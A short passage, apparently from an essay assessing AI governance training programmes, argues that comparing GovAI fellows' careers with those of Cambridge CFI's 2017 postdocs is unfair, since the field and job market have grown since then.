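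The job market has also changed too much for a direct comparison. When CFI's first postdocs arrived in 2017, AISI, Apollo and CLTR didn't exist, and there were few jobs in AI governance. A GovAI fellow who finished in 2025 could apply to all three, as well as to AI companies with large policy and safety teams. So GovAI's alumni might well do better than Cambridge's early postdocs even if their training were no better. Some of those postdocs also helped create the field that now hires GovAI's fellows, and the formula gives Cambridge no credit for that.
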